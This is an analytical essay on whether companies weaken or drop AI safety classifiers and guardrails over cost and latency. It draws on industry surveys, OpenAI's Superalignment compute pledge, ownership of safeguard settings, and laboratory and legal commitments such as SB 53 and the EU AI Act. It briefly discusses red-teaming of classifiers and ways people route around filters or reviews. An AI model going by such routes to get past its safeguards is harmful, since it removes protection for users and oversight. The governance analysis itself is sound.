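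Even so, Pereira told the conference that the fall in incidents was the number the team could use to justify months of work. The engineers had rejected the most expensive design at the start, but they could defend the cost of its replacement because fewer people were being abused.

Other DoorDash teams then asked for similar checks on profile pictures, reviews and possible fraud, so the engineers turned SafeChat into a general platform. Each team has its own keys for outside services, so DoorDash can trace each team's charges. Teams can also test a new check on past messages labelled by hand. In *After It Works*, Pereira describes going further by using the language model's decisions to retrain the cheap classifier, so that cost and delay keep falling.

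Pereira considers about 1,000 labelled examples enough for a test, partly because people stop labelling carefully when asked to do more. That may be too few to detect a weaker filter if the team picks messages at random. If 2 percent of messages are unsafe, the test will include about 20 of them, and a cheaper model that misses an extra 10 percent of those will miss only two more. The team would need to add known unsafe messages to the test to distinguish that loss from chance.

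## What surveys of AI teams show

Companies rarely announce that they have dropped an AI safeguard, so an anonymous survey would be a good way to find out how often it happens. No published survey appears to have asked AI teams whether they removed or weakened a safeguard because of its cost or the delay it caused. Several surveys from 2025 and 2026 asked related questions, but most of their sponsors sell security or monitoring software.

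### A claim without a count

Many people in the industry believe they already know which safeguards teams keep and why. Sphere Partners' *Guardrails That Do Not Cost You Latency* claims that a guardrail that noticeably delays every response "gets turned off — quietly, by an engineer under pressure." The article gives no number, example or source. Sphere sells checks that match text against fixed patterns, which takes less time than running a second model, so the claim also promotes its product.

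Other vendors describe the problem differently. The security site NHIMG warns that teams will narrow or bypass a control that is too expensive to run. Traefik's *Building Multi-Vendor AI Safety Pipelines* says that delay leads organisations to install one or two guards instead of the four or five they would like, so the missing guards were never adopted rather than removed. Signity Solutions' *AI Guardrails* says that teams most often quietly disable guardrails because they block legitimate requests. If so, teams would be just as likely to disable a faster guardrail. But Signity gives no count to support its claim either.

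In TechRadar's *Beware the token trap*, the head of a security company warns that organisations may increase their security risk by choosing AI models on price. This article, too, gives no figures on how often this happens.

The claim about slow guardrails is plausible where they are slow. tianpan.co's *The Alignment Tax* (2026), an engineering blog post, puts the delay from a typical classifier at 200 to 2,000 milliseconds. But Uber's experience contradicts the assumption in Sphere's article that any second model is too slow to run on every request. Pal and colleagues report that calls to Uber's guardrail model took a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds, and that 90 percent took no more than about 61 milliseconds. They chose a model that uses only a small part of its network for each token. They also reject the longest 2.1 percent of prompts before the model processes them.

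### The closest anyone has come to asking

Check Point's *2026 Cloud Security Report* comes closest to the missing question. The research firm Cybersecurity Insiders surveyed 1,042 security and IT professionals in early 2026 with support from Check Point, which sells firewalls. Among other things, the firm asked how teams typically respond when security controls "create friction or latency for AI workloads."

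| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Work with the security team | 31% |
| Request a formal exception | 24% |
| Sometimes bypass the control without approval | 29% |
| Frequently bypass the control without approval | 13% |
| No friction | 3% |

The 42 percent who reported bypassing don't clearly confirm Sphere's claim. Check Point interprets the answers as being about employees who, for example, paste company data into a personal chatbot account, avoiding a check that stays on for everyone else. The words "teams" and "AI workloads" could equally describe engineers who route an application around its filter, and the results don't separate the two groups. Even the respondents who had engineers in mind may not have been thinking of slow filters, because "friction" could also mean an approval form or a blocked website.

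The same survey found that only 17 percent of organisations had broadly deployed controls that inspect a model's inputs and outputs as it runs. The other answers covered partial use, pilots, plans and no plans. The survey had no answer for companies that had removed their controls, so they would have looked the same as companies that had never installed any. Most of the missing controls were probably never installed, since 30 percent of the organisations had no generative AI in production. If every company with broad controls was among the other 70 percent, then 24 percent of that group had them.

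Check Point also found that only 24 percent of organisations could fully inspect AI traffic without slowing applications. This is similar to the problem described by the firewall administrators who told McAfee they had switched off inspection for speed. But the other 76 percent include organisations that were unsure of their tools, and the question didn't cover what organisations did about the slowdown.

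Cybersecurity Insiders surveyed 1,253 security professionals for Netskope's *AI Risk and Readiness Report 2026* (2026). Netskope, which sells cloud security, recommends blocking harmful AI activity in real time without adding latency, but the report mentions no survey question about whether latency had prevented anyone from doing this. Only 23 percent of organisations mainly enforced their AI policies in real time. When respondents named the biggest barrier to securing AI, 34 percent chose business pressure to adopt AI faster than security could follow, and 14 percent chose budget, which came fourth. This suggests that haste prevents more safeguards from being installed than lack of money does, although the business pressure could include complaints about slow checks.

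### What engineers say about delay and cost

In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* survey, about a third of respondents named quality as the biggest barrier to putting agents into production, and 20 percent named latency, the second most common answer. In organisations with more than 2,000 employees, security came second at 24.9 percent, ahead of latency. The public survey received 1,340 responses between 18 November and 2 December 2025. LangChain makes tools for building agents and sells software for monitoring them.

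The 20 percent of respondents who cited delays were describing the whole agent, so the survey doesn't show how many blamed a safeguard. An agent that calls a model ten times before it answers will be slow with or without a filter, and LangChain links the delays to agents that work in many steps.

In LangChain's survey, about 89 percent of organisations had some form of observability, and 62 percent could trace an agent's individual steps. Only 52.4 percent ran offline evaluations, which test an agent on prepared examples, and 37.3 percent evaluated its performance on live traffic. At least about a quarter of organisations could therefore see how long each step took but did not evaluate the results in live use. Most evaluations probably check whether answers are correct, so the share of organisations that measure what a safeguard stops is likely to be well below 37 percent. This supports the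 premise that teams see a safeguard's delay more easily than its benefit.

LangChain also found that respondents mentioned cost less often than in earlier years, but that finding soon became outdated. In Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), 40 percent of respondents said that cost regularly shaped how ambitiously they used AI, and another 36 percent said it sometimes did. Amplify, an investment firm, ran the survey with two software companies and received 1,048 responses (Yaron, *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*, 2026). EY's *C-Suites Pivot from AI Adoption to Unlocking Value* (2026) reports that most of the senior decision-makers it surveyed, at least 500 people in the United States, were reconsidering their approach to AI because of token costs.

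The evidence that this pressure falls on classifiers is weaker, because many teams rely on other safeguards. The most common ones in Amplify's survey were human approval and limits on what an agent may do. Georgian's *The Governance Gap* (2026), a survey of 252 technical decision-makers at software companies, found that 75 percent used human approval and 56 percent used sandboxes. Only 29 percent used rules that software enforces automatically, and 6 percent had no safeguards. The published answers don't include content classifiers. The cost of human approval doesn't appear on an AI supplier's invoice, so a manager trying to reduce token costs may never look at it.

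Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025) covers a smaller but more carefully screened group. It drew 1,837 responses in August 2025 but concentrates on the 95 people who had agents in live use. Fewer than a third of them were satisfied with their observability and guardrails. It's unclear how far this applies to guardrails, because a more detailed passage attributes the low ratings to observability and evaluation. Nearly half were considering alternatives, which suggests that dissatisfied teams often look for a replacement. Cleanlab sells tools for making AI more reliable, so it would benefit if they did.

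Cleanlab also found that cost was the top concern for smaller deployments, while latency and reliability were the main concerns for agents with heavy traffic. A growing company might therefore object first to a classifier's price and later to the delay it adds.

### Many agents have time to spare

The delay a safeguard adds matters only if someone is waiting for the response. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams about the agents they had built. Most of the researchers work at universities, and others work at IBM and an Italian bank. Of the 53 respondents who had a deployed agent and answered the latency question, 66 percent could tolerate response times of minutes or longer.

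According to the interviews, this is because most of the agents did background work, such as preparing requests for insurance approval or helping engineers sort through incidents, and were still about ten times faster than people. Fifteen of the 20 could work asynchronously, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. Only five needed to respond in real time, including voice agents, for which latency was the main difficulty.

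The check in *StepGuard* added about 2.5 seconds per task, which an agent with five minutes to finish could easily accommodate. Teams also told Pan and colleagues that the cost of running their agents was negligible next to the salaries of the experts the agents supported, such as doctors and senior engineers. A team in that position has little reason to drop a classifier because of delay or cost.

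These results come from a small sample recruited largely through the researchers' professional networks and events. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 53 to 79 percent. The teams running pilots may also tolerate less delay once they have more users. But the finding is consistent with LangChain's survey, in which 80 percent of respondents named something other than latency as their biggest barrier. The argument about delay applies mainly to chatbots, voice agents and other products that keep a person waiting.

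### Companies that give up capability for security

Some companies accept delays and less capable AI agents for the sake of security. *The State of AI Friction* (Steffen, 2026) describes an April 2026 survey of 152 IT and security leaders by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates. Of the respondents, 82.9 percent agreed that security or compliance reviews had delayed AI projects, and two thirds of those with delays had waited a month or longer. In 81.6 percent of the organisations, security concerns had at least occasionally led teams to release AI agents in a "diminished" state, for example with fewer permissions or less autonomy.

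The wording of the question probably inflated the 81.6 percent. Respondents could answer that this happened frequently, occasionally or rarely, or that they had not yet tried to deploy agents with access to their systems, but they had no way to answer that they had deployed such agents and never restricted them. Lagonsin (2026), in *Enterprise AI deployments slowed by security reviews*, also identifies the survey's publisher as Protegrity, which sells data protection and would like companies to replace slow reviews with its kind of product.

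Even so, the results show that many companies accept delays and less useful products for the sake of security. This may be partly because the chief information security officer approved AI systems before release in 47.4 percent of the organisations. In those organisations, a team that wanted a faster product could not waive the check on its own, although it might still be able to change a filter's settings after the release.

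The white paper's proposals also show how making a safeguard's costs visible can put pressure on it. Steffen calls the delays and restrictions a "friction tax," notes that they have no line item, and advises boards to track the cost of compliance. The paper doesn't estimate how many leaks or attacks the reviews prevented, so a board that followed the advice would regularly see what the reviews cost but have no comparable figure for their benefits.

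WitnessAI's *The Hidden Cost of Enterprise AI* (2026) reports a Harris Poll survey of 300 senior executives in the United States, conducted in May and June 2026. In 38 percent of companies, the finance department reviewed AI spending but did not separately model AI risk, while in 46 percent the chief financial officer modelled both returns and risk. More than half of the executives said they put between 21 and 45 percent of their AI budgets into risk management and governance. WitnessAI sells AI security, and executives may have been generous in what they counted as risk spending, but the survey shows no sign that companies are refusing to pay for safety in general.

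### How far to trust these surveys

| Survey | Date | Respondents | What the sponsor sells | Closest question to the missing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | July–October 2025 | 306, of whom 53 gave the latency figures | Nothing (academic study) | How long can users wait? |
| Cleanlab | August 2025 | 95 with live agents | AI reliability tools | Are you satisfied with your tools? |
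| LangChain | November–December 2025 | 1,340 | Agent monitoring | What is the biggest barrier to production? |
| Check Point | Early 2026 | 1,042 | Firewalls and AI security | How do teams respond to friction or latency? |
| Netskope | Early 2026 | 1,253 | Cloud and AI security | What is the biggest barrier to securing AI? |
| Steffen | April 2026 | 152 | Data protection | Have security concerns restricted your agents? |
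| WitnessAI | May–June 2026 | 300 | AI security | How much of the AI budget goes to managing risk? |

Who answers a survey can affect its results more than how many people answer. LangChain found that 57 percent of its respondents had agents in production, while Cleanlab had found 5 percent three months earlier. That gap is too large to be growth over three months. Cleanlab excluded pilots, and a public survey about building agents, like LangChain's, tends to attract people who build them.

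The two surveys by Cybersecurity Insiders report margins of error of about 3 percentage points. Those margins apply to random samples of that size, but Check Point's respondents came from an online community that security professionals choose to join. In Check Point's survey, 52 percent of organisations were increasing their dedicated AI security budgets, while in Netskope's, 90 percent expected to spend more on AI security controls. Slight differences in the questions and respondents apparently produced this 38-point gap.

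Confidence also varies with seniority. In the WitnessAI survey, 68 percent of top executives were fully confident in their visibility into the company's AI tools, compared with 46 percent of vice presidents, who are closer to the work. A chief executive may honestly report that a filter is running when an engineer has disconnected it.

Each of these surveys also describes a single point in time. Finding out whether companies had removed safeguards would require asking about the past or surveying the same companies again later.

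### A question that would settle the matter

People will admit to cutting corners if someone asks. In LaunchDarkly's *Guardrails Don't Prevent Incidents*, 81 percent of respondents said they had released software changes with unresolved risks because of pressure to deliver. Notion (2026), which helped run Amplify's survey, published a question on whether cost had ever made respondents "dial back" their AI ambitions. A similar question about safeguards would take a minute to answer, but it would need several parts to be useful:

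1. Which safeguards have run on your system's live traffic at any time in the past 12 months?
2. What has happened to each one? (It is unchanged, was redesigned, now checks less traffic, now checks later, uses a weaker model or is switched off.)
3. What were the reasons for any change? (Cost, delay, blocking of legitimate requests, replacement by another safeguard, or something else.)
4. Before the change, could the team see the safeguard's cost, its delay and the number of harmful outputs it stopped, each as a separate figure?
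5. Did anyone test detection before and after the change?
6. Did you reject any other safeguard during the year because of its expected cost or delay?

The survey should be anonymous and go to the engineers who can change the settings. The second question distinguishes removing a safeguard from thinning it, and the third distinguishes cost and delay from false alarms. The fifth helps distinguish a cheaper rebuild from a weaker check, and the last would identify some of the safeguards that companies never adopted.

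The answers to the fourth question would test the main argument. Suppose that 5 percent of teams that couldn't see a safeguard's cost had weakened it to save money or time, compared with 10 percent of teams that could. A survey would need about 435 teams in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With 95 teams, as in Cleanlab's survey, it would find about two cases in one group and five in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. LangChain reached about 770 people with agents in production, so a survey of the right size is feasible.

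A difference between the groups still wouldn't prove that visibility caused the cuts. Companies are more likely to track the cost of an expensive safeguard, and also more likely to cut it. The survey would therefore have to compare safeguards of similar cost.

Monitoring companies could use traces instead of relying on people's memory. Datadog, for example, could count how many classifiers stop appearing in traces while the assistants they protected keep running, if its customers label their safeguards. The traces wouldn't show why a classifier disappeared, but Datadog could send those customers the survey to find out.

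## Budgets, owners and legal duties that protect a safeguard

Nearly half of the organisations in Steffen's survey had a security chief approve AI systems before release, but approval at launch doesn't stop anyone from weakening a filter a year later. A reserved budget, an owner who can refuse changes, or a public commitment or law could protect a safeguard for longer. OpenAI tried to reserve computing power for safety research in 2023, but its pledge was almost impossible to check.

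### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised that, over four years, it would devote to this problem 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team.

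Ten months later both had resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never received close to 20 percent. Its compute came from a general budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected this team's requests.

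Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute." One source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning, and most said the problem grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman. Altman soon returned. According to the sources, Sutskever never came back to work, and he had been the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. The pledge had evidently not given the team a secure claim to any compute.

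According to Tech Brew's summary, a 2026 New Yorker investigation found that the team received about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware.

### A share of what?

The pledge covered a share of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not of everything it would acquire later. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, it had to devote 20 to the problem. If it then used 1,000 units over the four years, it could keep its promise with 2 percent of the total.

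The schedule was also unclear. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether to expect 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. At 5 percent a year, the team should have received about 4 percent of the secured compute in its ten months. If the New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent refers to the same total, the team got less than half that amount. But on the third schedule, that share would have been on target, with 14 to 17 percent still to come in the final year. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still claim that it will meet the pledge.

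OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions. In a 2024 letter on a U.S. Senate website, five senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its computing went to AI safety. OpenAI replied that it would keep the pledge, according to NDTV (2024). Altman then described the pledge as committing at least 20 percent of its computing to "safety efforts across the entire company."

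OpenAI had never promised the compute to one team alone, since it said in its 2023 announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. But unlike Altman's version, the announcement limited the compute to aligning superintelligence, and described work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as separate.

Under Altman's version, OpenAI might count the compute used to run safeguards as well as the compute used for research. Research compute is used for experiments, and a company can cut it without users noticing for years. Safeguards use compute to check live traffic, and the amount grows with the number of requests. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner used up to 16 percent of compute in some launches, so checks like it could fill much of a 20 percent target without any research on superintelligence. The Superalignment story is therefore evidence about research budgets. None of Kahn's sources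 described OpenAI switching off a live check to save compute.

An outsider auditing the pledge would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which projects counted and how much each one used. OpenAI's announcement gave none of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how they allocate compute, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. That would make a similar pledge much easier to check, as long as the laboratory kept the same categories from one report to the next.

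### Who pays and who can refuse

In the worked example, three products share a classifier that costs $20,000 a month. If they pay according to use, their managers could save $12,000, $6,000 and $2,000 a month by dropping it. If a central safety team pays, dropping it would save the managers no money, though it would still remove the 150-millisecond delay. But whoever controls the central budget could then remove the classifier from all three products with one decision. The Superalignment team's experience shows that a central budget can be vulnerable when its main defender leaves.

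Paying for a safeguard and having the power to remove it are separate matters, and a company can combine them in four ways:

| Who pays | Who controls the settings | Who gains from removal | Who must approve removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product team | Product team | Product team saves money and time | Its own manager |
| Product team | Safety team | Product team saves money and time | Safety team |
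| Safety team | Product team | Product team saves time, safety team saves money | The product's manager |
| Safety team | Safety team | Product team saves time, safety team saves money | Safety team, or the executives who set its budget |

The first arrangement is the riskiest, because the people who gain from removing the safeguard can also approve its removal. The second keeps the cost visible to the product team, which has a reason to ask for a cheaper design but can't switch the check off on its own. Google's C++ bounds checks came closest to this for single operations, where the security team made all seven exceptions. The third arrangement looks safer than the first but leaves the classifier exposed to complaints about speed, as firewall inspection was when network teams controlled the settings.

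Ordinary software tools can enforce the approval. GitHub, a service where companies store and review code, lets them name owners for particular files and require an owner's approval before a change takes effect. If the safety team owns the file with the classifier's settings, a product engineer can propose removing the classifier but can't do it alone. The list of owners needs the same protection, or an engineer could first remove the safety team from it.

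Anthropic planned something similar for its wider infrastructure. In an October 2024 plan that it called non-binding, the company said it would define new production infrastructure in code and have its security team review changes (Anthropic, 2026, a log of its safety policy's versions). Such a review covers only settings stored in the code. Engineers can weaken a safeguard without review if they can change a classifier's threshold on a dashboard or override a filter for a single request, as Azure allows.

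People can also get around a review by claiming to have permission. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports sworn testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, that Sam Altman incorrectly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Murati testified that she did not believe he was telling the truth. Her testimony came in a lawsuit against Altman and gives only her account. A company could reduce this risk by requiring the reviewing body to record every exemption itself.

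### What AI laboratories have promised to keep

In 2023, Anthropic published the first framework linking safeguards to a model's dangerous capabilities, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, specifies a safeguard for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For these models, Anthropic plans to keep "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers."

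This promise concerns how well the classifiers work, not how much compute Anthropic spends on them, so the company could greatly reduce that compute without breaking it. If it had promised to spend 23 percent of its compute on classifiers, its most successful redesign would have broken the promise by using less.

Anthropic's policy may still allow it to weaken its classifiers. The newer classifiers withstood red-teaming better than the originals, so if the originals set the standard, Anthropic could give up most of that improvement and still comply. The policy also promises "equally or more robust measures over time," which could mean that each improvement raises the standard, but it doesn't specify how to measure robustness.

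Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated system for attacking its own classifiers. Anthropic compared the system's findings with those of outsiders who attacked its biological weapons classifiers for rewards between April and September 2026, and concluded that it had met its goal of matching or exceeding them. Anthropic could also use the system to check whether a change to a classifier had weakened it, by running the same attacks before and after the change.

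Anthropic can change a safeguard without changing the policy. It publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and promises either to keep the safeguards they describe or to report noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. A weaker classifier could therefore run for months before the public heard about it. Anthropic also decides which changes are noteworthy. Readers can at least compare the sections on asynchronous monitoring and blocking classifiers in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) with those in later reports.

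Employees may notice sooner, because Anthropic shares the full report with at least 200 of them and lets staff report suspected violations of the policy anonymously. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its safeguards worked.

Anthropic's chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The officer is also responsible for making sure the policy has enough resources, although the policy sets no amount. Anthropic must publish each new version, with a record of the changes, by the day it takes effect.

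These steps haven't made the policy hard to change. Five versions took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Most made small changes, but version 3.0 was a complete rewrite. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. For future models, version 3.0 also replaced fixed lists of controls, which Anthropic found "overly rigid," with a requirement for a strong argument that the model is safe.

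GovAI considers it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about such limits than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. That is a fair defence of the rewrite, but the rewrite also makes missing safeguards harder to spot. Anyone can see that a classifier on a fixed list is missing, whereas judging a safety argument takes expertise and access to the evidence.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also tied safeguards to capability in their 2025 frameworks, but assessed the safeguards together rather than individually. Before OpenAI released a model with "High" capability, its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. An internal group advised on whether the safeguards were sufficient, and the company's leaders decided. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system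 without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI said so publicly. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required a company governance body to approve the safety argument before general release of a model that had reached a critical capability level. Under either framework, the company could replace or drop any one classifier if it judged the remaining safeguards adequate.

### What California requires

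California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these promises legal duties. Its main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

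SB 53 doesn't require any particular safeguard, so whether it protects a classifier depends on what the developer wrote in its framework. A developer that promised a certain level of protection would break the law by switching to a classifier that provided less, but one that promised only to "use classifiers" could probably still comply while checking just a tenth of its traffic.

Anthropic's promise about its classifiers may not be enforceable under laws such as SB 53, because Anthropic handles those laws' requirements in separate compliance documents. The promise would be binding under SB 53 only if those documents also contained it.

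California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework. If a developer spends $100 million a year answering requests and a safeguard adds 20 percent to that, dropping the safeguard would save $20 million a year, or 20 times the maximum penalty for one violation. A single fine probably wouldn't deter the company from dropping it, but the risk of bad publicity or several violations might.

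### What the European Union requires

The EU AI Act places stricter duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk." It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such risk. Providers must assess and reduce those risks, test their models against attack, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

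A voluntary code of practice, signed by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gives providers one way to show that they comply. Signatories commit to maintaining appropriate safeguards throughout the model's life and making them robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks. The code gives filtering inputs and outputs as an example. Signatories must send the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and any updates to it, and must update their report on a model if they have reason to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting its risks.

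The code can therefore cover weakening a safeguard as well as removing it. If a provider swaps in a weaker classifier and its safety case no longer holds, the provider must strengthen its protection or justify the change. But it can make a small reduction without telling anyone if it concludes that its safety case still holds.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
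| Removing a safeguard | A violation if the framework promised it | A violation if the remaining protection is inadequate |
| Thinning a safeguard | A violation if it breaks a specific promise | A violation if the remaining protection is inadequate |
| Who receives changes to the framework | The public, within 30 days | The AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

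For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum European fine would be €600 million. The fine is for breaking the Act, so a company that never signed the code can still be fined.

These duties fall on companies that develop the largest models. A company like DoorDash, which builds a chat filter for its own service, generally isn't covered. Its contracts may matter more. Under Microsoft's copyright commitment, for example, a customer that weakens its safeguard by switching to the asynchronous filter gives up some legal protection, even though the filter is still running.

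Stricter laws could let outsiders see more of the changes made inside AI companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include testing, auditing and evaluators embedded in those companies. An embedded evaluator with access to a classifier's settings and test results could spot a change that the company considered too small to report. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which already works with such evaluators, so the rules would probably require less new work from Anthropic than from some of its competitors.

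### When a safeguard is no longer needed

Strong protection can also keep a safeguard running after it has stopped being worth its cost. Suppose a new model refuses 95 of the 100 harmful requests that the $20,000-a-month classifier used to stop. The classifier now prevents five harmful outputs a month, so it breaks even only if each would have caused an average loss of $4,000, up from $200. If a rule forbids removing it, the company can't spend that money on a better check.

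Rules can also block improvements. A rule requiring Anthropic to keep its original pair of classifiers would have hindered the switch to the stronger exchange classifier.

Regular reviews can deal with this if they weigh what a safeguard prevents as well as what it costs. In 2024, after finishing a set of model evaluations three days late, Anthropic extended the interval its own rules allowed between evaluations from three months to six. According to its log, the shorter deadline led to rushed, lower-quality work. Anthropic published both the lapse and its reasons, so outsiders can judge for themselves whether it was right to relax a deadline it had recently missed.

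A review of a classifier should test it with known attacks instead of relying on past incidents. It should also consider overlapping safeguards together. If the model and the classifier would each stop the same 95 attacks, each looks unnecessary when tests remove it alone, and two teams could each remove one, leaving neither in place.
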